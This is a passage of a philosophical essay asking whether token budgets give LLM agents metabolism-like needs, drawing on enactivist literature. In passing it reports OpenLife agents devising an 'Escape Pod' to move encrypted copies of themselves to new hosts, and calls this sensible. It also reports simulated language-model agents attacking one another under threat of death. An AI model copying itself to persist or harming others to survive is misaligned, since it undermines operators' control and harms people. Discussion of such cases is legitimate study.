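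Barandiaran and Almendros add the case of a hospital patient. A nurse's care serves the patient's needs, but it is the nurse's action. Somebody can therefore have needs without acting on them. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, imagine a choice between unplugging an AI that begs to continue and unplugging the incubator of a pre-term baby that can't ask for anything. They would save the baby because it is a living body that maintains itself, however much help it gets.

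An operator's control over tokens at most makes an agent dependent on someone else, like a patient or a baby who has to be fed. Showing that the agent has no need requires showing that nothing in it is worse off when the tokens stop.

### What a spent budget puts at risk

The weights are affected least, since they are the same after a budget runs out as before. A provider might delete the weights of a model that too few customers used, and lack of money would then have destroyed them. But a single agent's budget hardly affects that decision, and the weights do nothing to maintain themselves.

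A run is a better candidate, because running out of tokens ends it. Some of what it uses also disappears without power: the chip keeps the results of earlier reading in memory, although the software can compute these again from the saved text. But a run also ends when it succeeds. If two runs have 100,000 tokens each, one might fix a bug after 40,000 and stop, while the other makes no progress until the harness cuts it off. If continuing were good for a run, the second would have done better, and a run that never finished its task would do best. But we call the first a success because somebody wanted the bug fixed.

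Some organisms also die soon after achieving something, as Pacific salmon do after spawning, so having a natural end doesn't rule out having needs. A salmon has to keep its body working until it reaches the spawning ground, and it uses up its own fat and muscle on the way. A run that is low on tokens hasn't used up any part of itself, and the shortage only limits how much longer it can continue.

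López-Díaz and Gershenson would call completing the task an external purpose, like that of a hammer, because somebody else assigned it to the run. Fixing a bug, for example, does nothing to maintain the run that fixes it, so failing isn't necessarily bad for the run, even though completing the task is its goal.

A deployment can lose more, including accounts, files and a reputation that took months to build. Masumori describes how the agents in OpenLife developed an "Escape Pod" protocol in case they lose a host machine. The group has to agree that the host is dead before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. Agents also sign digital fingerprints of one another's memories, which helps them recognize that a peer is still the same agent. These precautions are sensible, because an agent that loses its only set of files may be impossible to restore. But a starving animal can't copy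 itself, and running out of tokens doesn't in itself delete any files.

An idle deployment may also miss deadlines or lose customers. Whether this is bad for the deployment or only for its operator depends on which of them wanted to meet the deadlines and keep the customers. OpenLife is a hard case because the researchers assigned it no task. But they built it around persistence, so even its aim of continuing came partly from them.

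The third premise is therefore true of the weights, and true of a run unless continuing is good for it in some way nobody has yet identified. It is less certain for a deployment, which could be permanently damaged if a provider deleted its memory over unpaid rent. The harm would then come from losing the storage, not from having no tokens.

### The company and the wider arrangement

Perhaps the tokens serve the needs of something larger than the agent. A company that runs language models needs revenue and electricity. Its customers' payments cover wages and electricity, technicians and electricity keep the servers working, and the servers produce what the customers pay for. If revenue stops for long enough, the technicians leave, the servers shut down and the company ceases to exist, although the people and most of the machines are still there. The company does better on Di Paolo and Thompson's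 removal test than any of its agents, because many of the company's activities would stop without the others.

The agents don't necessarily share the company's need. A delivery firm can go bankrupt for lack of income, but its vans don't need money. The firm buys fuel because it needs the vans to run.

When an operator buys a million tokens from a provider, the operator's cost is the provider's income, so an agent that wastes its budget harms the operator and adds to the provider's revenue. The payment only transfers money between the two companies. Together, they use up electricity, hardware and people's working time. A token cap can therefore protect one company at the other's expense, whereas a power failure stops the work for both.

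Masumori emphasizes that an OpenLife agent's persistence depends on budgets, platforms, human oversight and recognition by its peers, and suggests that such dependence could help make autonomous agents compatible with people. Organisms depend on one another too, so this doesn't disqualify the agent. But in a closed network the dependence must be mutual. The platforms and the model's provider would carry on if all six agents vanished, so the agents use that arrangement more than they sustain it.

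A person and a language model in conversation form a much smaller arrangement. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that the model lacks true linguistic agency, but that the exchange is still a distributed form of sense-making, which it calls *susceptive*. The person has to do more of the work of sustaining the conversation than they would with another human. On this account, something can matter in the exchange without mattering to the model. If the person lost interest, the conversation would end however many tokens remained.

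### Electricity and the token count

A token balance doesn't measure the energy a data centre uses. This is the first problem with arguing that an agent has a metabolism in the data centre because computers use energy and wear out.

A token balance is a number in a database that software reduces after each call, whereas an electricity meter measures a physical flow. Producing tokens takes electricity, but either quantity can change without the other. An operator can double an agent's allowance without adding to the power supply, and a power cut stops an agent even if it has most of its balance left. An idle server draws power without reducing anyone's balance. One chip may also process requests from many customers at once, which makes it hard to attribute its power use to a particular agent.

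Token prices are only a rough guide to energy use. Caching text the model has already processed saves computation, but Opus 5's tenfold discount for it is a round number the provider chose, not a measurement of the energy saved.

Defenders of the reply can appeal to electricity instead of tokens. Bekkers and Ciaunica answer that this confuses the metabolism of the support system with the nature of the algorithm. In their view, the data centre consumes the energy, while the algorithm is a pattern that people impose on hardware with no stake in the algorithm's survival. Like Nave, they argue that hardware merely stops when the power fails, whereas an organism begins to decay when its metabolism stops.

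Their wider theory, Biological Idealism, holds that consciousness is fundamental and that a living body is how an individual mind appears from outside. That claim is controversial, but the distinction between a program and its support system doesn't depend on it.

The distinction needs some defence, because people don't usually treat the heart and liver as a separate support system for the brain. But the brain helps to maintain the heart and liver by controlling breathing and getting the body fed, while a coding agent normally does nothing for the chips it runs on. Some software does help to maintain its own hardware. Data centres use programs to control their cooling, and such a program may run on servers that would overheat without it. This is a real loop, like the one Nave found in the electricity grid's control centre. However, servers normally slow down or switch off before heat destroys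 them, and the coding agent is not part of the loop.

Wear supports the comparison even less. Electric current gradually displaces metal in a chip's wiring, and heat speeds this up, so running a chip hard tends to shorten its life. The electricity a chip draws doesn't repair this damage, whereas the body uses food to repair worn tissue. Too little activity can also harm the body, but a chip doesn't deteriorate from lack of computation. Astronauts, for example, lose muscle and bone in orbit because their bodies have so little weight to support.

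Bekkers and Ciaunica also argue that training a model is unlike the growth of an embryo, because training adjusts the weights on an existing machine to reduce an error that somebody else defined, while an embryo builds its own body. They accept that a silicon system could qualify if it produced its own components and boundary, but they would regard it as a new form of life, not as a machine in the usual sense.

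### What critics say of language models

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that people use language as embodied, precarious participants in shared activities, and that language models lack embodiment, precariousness and participation. They write that models have "nothing at stake", because a model contains no self-producing processes that are in danger of breaking down and that its behaviour helps to stabilize. ChatGPT therefore risks nothing by answering a prompt. The values in the exchange belong to the user and to the engineers, developers and companies behind the system.

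Birhane and McGann's idea of precariousness covers more than metabolism. A conversation can also break down, so the people in it have to keep repairing misunderstandings. They distinguish this from *precarity*, a person's vulnerability to injustice, exploitation or injury through taking part in society. Their main example involves both. On social media, people use substitute words known as "algospeak", such as "unalive" for "dead", to get past automated moderation. People invented these words because they urgently wanted to go on discussing subjects such as death, sex and mental health.

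Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words in response to the right prompts, but doubt that it would do so spontaneously to keep a conversation alive. If models were under pressure to do this, they suggest, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. This argument looks weaker now that OpenLife's agents have tried other platforms and changed what they wrote when websites blocked or ignored them. However, the agents' prompts and harness encouraged them to persist, so this behaviour could still reflect the researchers' values. Birhane and McGann also cite failings of early chatbots, such as losing track of a conversation, that later models have largely overcome. Neither development affects their claim that a model has no self-production to protect.

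A more constructive reply is to try to build what is missing. Birhane and McGann allow that engineers might one day create an artificial linguistic agent, though they say fluent text wouldn't be evidence of success. Chen and Chen turn Birhane and McGann's three characteristics into engineering conditions, which one continuing individual has to meet together. In their comparison of existing systems, disembodied agents that use language strategically meet the participation condition but fail on embodiment and precariousness. The ability to negotiate or plan is therefore not enough for a language model to meet even this looser standard.

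Barandiaran and Almendros likewise conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. They argue that training on human writing gives a model's output the structure of purposeful action, and that further training keeps the output within bounds people find acceptable. Neither, they say, gives the model any concern about whether it achieves a goal. As evidence, they note that ChatGPT could often find its errors when asked but didn't notice them unprompted. Current coding agents routinely run tests, read the failures and try again without a user's help. This weakens the evidence but not the main claim, since an agent can correct itself by a standard that came from someone else.

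Their theory leaves more room for other kinds of agent than this verdict might suggest, because it holds that norms can also come from a self-sustaining network of habits. A philosopher struggling to write a good sentence is trying to live up to an identity as a philosopher, not to satisfy hunger. An OpenLife agent that reads and rewrites its own identity file looks a little like this. However, the file would stay the same if the agent never ran again, whereas habits tend to weaken without practice.

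### Whose standards an agent follows

A system can correct itself without having its own norms, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate them by asking whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether the criteria it uses are its own. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

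A control system can register how far it is from a target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can do more because it judges an action by its consequences over time, so it might learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. In both cases, somebody outside the system normally supplies the target or reward. Rafiee and Sutton consider methods that reward a program for its own learning progress or let it construct new goals. They regard these as steps towards more independent standards, but not as autonomy in the enactivist sense.

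An agent trained to ration its tokens would fit the same description. It might notice that a search was unlikely to help, save the tokens for a later step and finish well within its budget. The agent would be better at evaluating its token use, but the operator would still have decided what counted as good use.

López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against inferring norms from stability alone. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms governing their persistence have different origins. If a system counted as an agent whenever an observer identified a state it tends to return to, we couldn't distinguish a norm the system generates from a function a user imposes. They treat the origin of purpose as one consideration among several, since by itself it doesn't separate every organism from every possible machine.

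Adding living parts doesn't necessarily make the standards internal either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) discusses a mobile robot that Nasuto and colleagues connected to a culture of living rat neurons, which received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. The neurons needed nutrients, but steering the robot did nothing to obtain them. Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of independent agency, which they attribute to the lack of metabolic organization in the system as a whole. The experiment illustrates their view well but is weak evidence for it, because a small culture of neurons might fail to show agency for many other reasons.

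They use "tin-can robot" for a machine whose parts engineers made and connected from outside. They object to its values because designers assigned them, much as Froese and Ziemke object to a robot's hunger input. They leave open whether an artificial system could have the metabolic organization that, on their account, gives an organism values of its own.

Rafiee and Sutton end by asking whether self-maintenance for an artificial agent means looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned competence, which a designer of such a system would have to decide. Competence is an interesting candidate because it can deteriorate in a network that keeps training. The network may lose old skills as it acquires new ones (catastrophic forgetting) and may also become worse at learning. Suppose an agent had to spend tokens on practice to preserve the skills it used to earn those tokens. Running short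 would then damage those skills, and a new allowance wouldn't immediately restore them unless somebody had saved a copy of the earlier weights.

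## Whether precariousness can exist without metabolism

Skills fade without practice, which suggests that something other than a body could be precarious, meaning liable to run down once the network that sustains it stops. Enactivists disagree about whether this is possible. If only living bodies can be precarious, tokens can't do for today's software agents what food does for an organism. But an agent might lose something by not running if habits can be precarious too, even though its weights stay the same.

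### Living bodies, microbes and habits

Froese and Ziemke describe an early version of the dispute. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy a "viability constraint", a term they left vague so that it could cover machines. Their example is a robot on a table that has to keep moving without falling off the edge. Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi replied that a cognitive system must also constitute its own identity, as a cell does by producing itself.

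Froese and Ziemke agree with the reply. They imagine adding a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though crossing makes no difference to it. A token cap is like a line on the table where somebody switches the robot off.

Findings in biology also challenge autopoiesis, the idea that bodies produce themselves. In the human large intestine, for example, bacteria ferment fibre into butyrate, which supplies much of the energy used by the cells lining the intestine. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, argue that research on metabolism and on the microbes inside animals emphasizes symbiosis and dependence on other organisms, and conclude that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoiesis.

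This helps the case for software less than it might seem. The bacteria and the intestine each have a metabolism and help sustain each other. An agent whose provider would carry on without it is more like a customer than a symbiont. Loosening the tie to self-production also doesn't loosen the tie to metabolism, since much of the pressure to loosen the first comes from research on metabolism.

Barandiaran has developed an alternative in which habits can also be autonomous, including in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), a book he wrote with Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann. *Bringing Forth Within* quotes his remark that a habit can take on "a life of its own" through repetition, as both the cause and the consequence of its enactment. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* adds that a habit "calls" for its exercise, and that exercising it makes it more durable.

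Suppose a woman walks to work along a river, and each walk makes her a little more likely to go that way the next day. If a fence closed the path for a year, the habit might disappear while she stayed healthy. The habit therefore has its own conditions of viability, such as an open path and frequent enough repetition. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* reports the view that habits are basic units of mental life, roughly as self-producing cells are basic units of biological life.

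Smoking is a habit that keeps itself going while damaging the smoker's lungs. This is good evidence that what sustains a habit can differ from what sustains the body, but not that a habit could exist without a living body. *Attention is all they need* (2024) describes habits as nested within the autonomy of a living organism, with supports in the brain, the body and the surroundings.

### A simulated robot whose habits fade

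Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulated robot whose habits fade unless it performs them. They compare the process to a path across a field, where walkers wear down the grass and the worn grass attracts more walkers.

As the robot moves, the program records points called nodes. Each node stores a combination of sensor readings and motor settings, how these were changing at the time, and a weight. When the robot gets into a similar state again, the nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before. A node's weight *w* changes at the rate

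d*w*/d*t* = 10*c* − 1

where *c* is the closeness of the robot's current state to the stored one. It is 1 for an exact match and falls quickly towards 0. A node therefore loses 1 unit of weight per unit of time while the robot is doing something else, and gains up to 9 when the robot returns to that state. To keep its weight steady, *c* has to average 0.1. After 1,000 units of time without a visit, a node has about 15 per cent of its initial influence. The program averages the influence of nearby nodes, so a faded node loses out to fresher ones.

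Egbert and Barandiaran trained a two-wheeled robot to approach a light for 100 units of time, then let the nodes control it. They moved it to a random place every 50 units. Each approach renewed the nodes, so the robot kept approaching the light for longer than the original nodes could have remained effective without reinforcement. Another robot, which started with 5,000 random nodes and no training, still settled into repeated movements, such as moving around the light in a square with rounded corners. Some habits ended themselves. One robot turned in a tight loop that drifted slightly closer to the light each time, until it reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement.

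The experiments show that a pattern nobody designed can last because a robot keeps performing it. They are weaker evidence that software can be precarious, because a programmer wrote the −1 into the equation and nothing fades while the computer is paused. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that the model contains no thermodynamics, but they compare its habits to metabolism because both are precarious, maintain themselves through repeating cycles and need a suitable environment. They leave open whether autonomy requires only one habit or an ecology of them.

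Many people can still ride a bicycle after ten years without practice, so a habit that a person forms by repetition doesn't always need repetition to last.

### A persona that lasts because the agent rereads it

The text a software agent produces can shape what it does later. Barandiaran and Almendros note that a model in a suitable harness can partly reshape the course of its own processing by feeding its output back in. Agents in OpenLife, the experiment with real budgets, went further by rewriting the files that defined their identity at the start of each new run.

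A small working habit may be a better candidate for precariousness than a whole persona. Suppose an agent happens to put the date at the top of a note. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, so each dated note makes the next one more likely. Compaction later replaces the old notes with a summary. The habit may carry over through the summary or the most recent notes if the agent has kept dating them, but it will probably disappear if the agent has stopped. Nobody chose this habit, and it would last only by being repeated.

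Such a pattern does better on Di Paolo and Thompson's removal test than the agent loop as a whole. A user's prompt can keep the loop going without the agent's earlier text, but an ordinary prompt wouldn't get the agent to start dating its notes again. Somebody could tell it to, but people can also teach one another lost habits, so the fact that the pattern can be restored doesn't show that it was never precarious.

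A persona is harder to assess because something besides the identity file may sustain it. A researcher could test this by deleting the file and letting the agent write a new one. If the same cheerful assistant reappeared, the model's training was probably sustaining it, and rewriting the file was not necessary. If the new persona was quite different, the old one had depended at least partly on the file.

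Even then, tokens wouldn't sustain the persona as food sustains a body. Repetition sustains it, and the agent uses tokens for any activity, including activity that wears the persona away. In the earlier example of a 200,000-token window, the harness compacts the context every 60 steps or so. That happens about once a week for an agent that takes 10 steps a day, and ten times a day for one that takes 600. The busier agent uses far more tokens and has more occasions to lose the habit. Unlike a starving organism, an agent with no tokens would lose nothing, because its context would stay unchanged.

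An operator could change this by making old text expire. Suppose the harness deletes an identity file that the agent hasn't rewritten for 30 days. If the file is 2,000 tokens long, reading it and writing a new version would cost about 6 cents at Opus 5's prices. The persona would then cost about 6 cents a month to maintain, and an agent that ran out of money for long enough would lose it. This is probably the closest a token budget could come to metabolic need without changing the hardware. But the file would decay only because of a rule that the agent does nothing to maintain, which is the weakness Di Paolo and Thompson found in programmed decay. The operator could also remove the need by disabling the rule or keeping a backup.

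*Incorporating Machine-Others* is more concerned with the habits of people who use language models. People learn to regulate themselves partly by regulating their dealings with others, for example by choosing the right tone and words. The paper warns that someone who leaves those choices to a model could lose some of this ability through disuse. If so, the person has a precarious habit but the model doesn't, because its weights stay the same however rarely anyone asks it to choose a tone.

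### Proposals to build machines with needs

Froese and Ziemke want machines that generate their own identity by producing and maintaining themselves as distinct systems. The machines must also be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, steering away from conditions that would destroy them. A robot that keeps the same identity when it is switched off fails the first requirement.

They call this requirement the hard problem of enactive AI, because an engineer can't meet it by assembling an agent. Artificial evolution doesn't solve the problem either, since a designer has to specify the individuals it selects from. The engineer would have to design an environment in which an agent forms by itself. The agent's existence as a distinct thing would then be at risk. A token budget doesn't meet the requirement, because an operator can only give one to an agent that already exists.

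Froese and Ziemke require only that a system generate its identity "at some level of description", which leaves room for habits. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) explains that engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves. Di Paolo first proposed in 2003 that they could instead build robots whose patterns of behaviour sustain themselves, as in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulation. A habit would then be at risk, and a token budget would matter only because the system needs tokens to exercise that habit.

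#### Batteries and heat

It is easy to give a robot a battery and make it look for a charger, but Di Paolo has long argued that a battery level alone is not enough to give a robot needs of its own. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) holds that a cognitive system gets its identity from operational closure, and that this identity makes norms possible. An ordinary battery powers the robot without helping to produce it, so a flat one puts only the robot's operation at risk. For the same reason, a token budget is not enough to give a language model needs of its own.

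*Energentic Intelligence* (Karagöz, 2025) makes survival an agent's whole objective. In the simulation, an agent gathers energy on a grid and has to avoid running out of energy or overheating. An agent that computed at a constant rate failed by the fifth step. One that only gathered energy survived but computed nothing, while one that learned to balance gathering and computing survived and computed intermittently.

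Karagöz describes this last agent as "choosing to live", but it learned from a reward function that Karagöz wrote to favour safe levels of energy and heat. The agent could stop running, and in a physical version overheating might also damage the hardware. Karagöz measures survival by how long an agent's total energy intake at least matches its total use. A token budget that is replenished could pass an equivalent test, which suggests that the test measures whether supply keeps up with use more than it measures self-production.

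#### Bodies that can be hurt

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with a stake in their own survival. The robots would have soft bodies with sensors throughout, so they could detect threats to their integrity and act to preserve it. Recharging would not undo damage to such a body, so the robot's situation would be closer to an organism's than that of a robot that only has to keep its battery charged. A token budget would not satisfy the proposal, although running out of tokens could lead to damage. If a language model was steering the robot on a staircase and ran out, the robot could fall, and more tokens would not repair it.

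*AGI Needs Hunger* argues that AI systems lack any internal pressure to persist because they don't experience metabolic scarcity. It predicts that general intelligence will need "artificial hunger", an internal energetic imperative that puts the system's viability at risk, to have real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness. A token budget supplies scarcity. But the argument builds on a theory in which a system thinks by means of its physical self-maintenance, so scarcity alone, as in Li's experiment, wouldn't be enough.

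Damasio also co-authored a more formal proposal, *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). It sets two conditions for embodiment, with names borrowed from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. *Being-in-the-world* means that an agent's sensors, actuators and rules for choosing actions are parts of its environment, so events there can change them. *Being-towards-death* means that the agent drifts towards a terminal state unless it acts to prevent this. A terminal state is one that no action can change.

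From these conditions they derive two drives, one to stay intact and one to gain *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future states. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state, where every action has the same result, so an agent that keeps its options open is generally safer. They suggest that care for others could develop as an extension of this striving, because helping others survive carries what an agent values beyond its own lifetime.

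The agent's ability to sense, choose and act would be at risk. A token budget meets part of the definition, because an agent with no tokens can't do anything to change its situation, and one with few may lose access to paid tools, which is a little like losing a sense or a limb. But the balance doesn't fall while the agent is idle, and a payment reverses the supposed death. Christov-Moore and colleagues require a terminal state to be practically irreversible, and give a broken glass jar as an example of a change that is hard to undo.

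The weakest part of Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument is the step from vulnerability to care. An agent that seeks control over its future could help its neighbours or take their resources. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, the same threat of death led some models to attack and another to share. The agents were language models with a simulated energy level, so the result doesn't refute a theory about embodied agents. Christov-Moore and colleagues plan simulations to study how such drives work in practice.

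### Limits on every physical processor

A critic of enactivism might say that norms don't need a body at risk because every physical processor has to work within limits. No machine or animal can take in all information, use unlimited energy or compute every possibility. Each has to do some things at the expense of others, so it can do better or worse. If limits ground norms, a context window and a token budget could ground them just as well as hunger does.

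Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, starts from limits of this kind. Whatever a system is made of, limited bandwidth requires a way to set priorities, limited energy requires a way to start and stop processing, and limited computation requires shortcuts. Language models have all three. They pick out relevant text by attention, stop when they produce an end marker, and have weights that are a compressed record of their training.

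Sarma thinks a system needs more than these limits to have norms. It also needs boundaries that it won't trade for anything else, and an alarm that halts it when it is about to cross one. The alarm can't depend on reasoning, because that reasoning might be faulty, and a second reasoning process to check it would need checking too. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when its software hangs.

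A harness that enforces a token cap works somewhat like a watchdog timer, since it ends a run regardless of the model's conclusions. But it fails Sarma's test because it only counts tokens, while the test requires an alarm that is an integral part of the agent and responds to the violation of a norm.

The more general argument from limits also has a gap, because a limit can explain what a system does without explaining why that is good or bad. A calculator with little memory has to round its answers, but whether a rounded answer is good or bad depends on what the user needs. Similarly, a token budget forces an agent to leave some files unread, but doesn't make it wrong to skip any particular one. The gap doesn't arise for Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, because the chemistry that uses food breaks down when there is too little of it.

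Sarma also concludes that language models can't be governed by norms at all, because maximizing a score determines everything they do. This is less convincing, because training adjusts a model's weights to raise a score, but the finished model computes with those weights and doesn't need the score. Sarma makes a similar point in defence of people, who are products of natural selection but don't spend their lives maximizing their number of offspring. It isn't clear why the same point wouldn't apply to a trained model. If it does, software might have norms without any precariousness, but the norms would come from how it works and not from its budget.

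### Minds with nothing at risk

Many philosophers and AI researchers deny that a mind needs to be precarious. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence by motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent without a body can have all four if it is grounded, meaning roughly that its internal states are connected to the world it deals with. Their example is a language-model agent in a digital environment.

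A long tradition explains the mind as information processing. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate it with someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. On this account, the inference makes the behaviour intelligent, and a language model can make the same inference. The philosopher Luciano Floridi separates agency from intelligence. He argues that systems like GPT have agency, because they can act without somebody directing them, but lack intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros object that this makes it hard to distinguish an action, such as reaching for a bicycle, from an event, such as being blown towards it by the wind.

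If Ma and Narayanan are right, whether token limits resemble hunger has little bearing on whether an agent is intelligent. The limits would affect how much the agent can do, but they wouldn't explain why it can think. Running out of tokens might still be bad for an agent with desires of its own, because it could frustrate those desires by leaving something the agent wanted unfinished. This harm wouldn't require the agent to starve or decay.

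A thought experiment supports the view that minds don't need precariousness. Suppose doctors could transfer all of a woman's bodily repair to outside machines, so that nothing she did could affect her survival. She would presumably still care about her friends and want to finish her novel. Enactivists can reply that she formed these concerns during a vulnerable life, and that her friendships and habits still need upkeep. A being that had never been vulnerable in any way would be a better test, but people's intuitions about it are much less reliable.

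A language model is perhaps the nearest existing case, but its behaviour doesn't settle the question. When a model reasons well about what to do next, someone who explains the mind as information processing can count this as evidence of a mind, while Barandiaran and Almendros can attribute the output's purposeful structure to the human writing in the model's training data.

The disagreement is sharpest over motivation. If steering towards a goal is enough for motivation, as when a chess program steers towards checkmate, then an agent without a body can be motivated. If the outcome also has to matter to the agent, those who reject precariousness need another explanation of why it matters. Enactivists explain it by precariousness, but all the undisputed examples of things mattering to someone involve living organisms. Organisms share many other features, so these examples can't show that precariousness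 is responsible.
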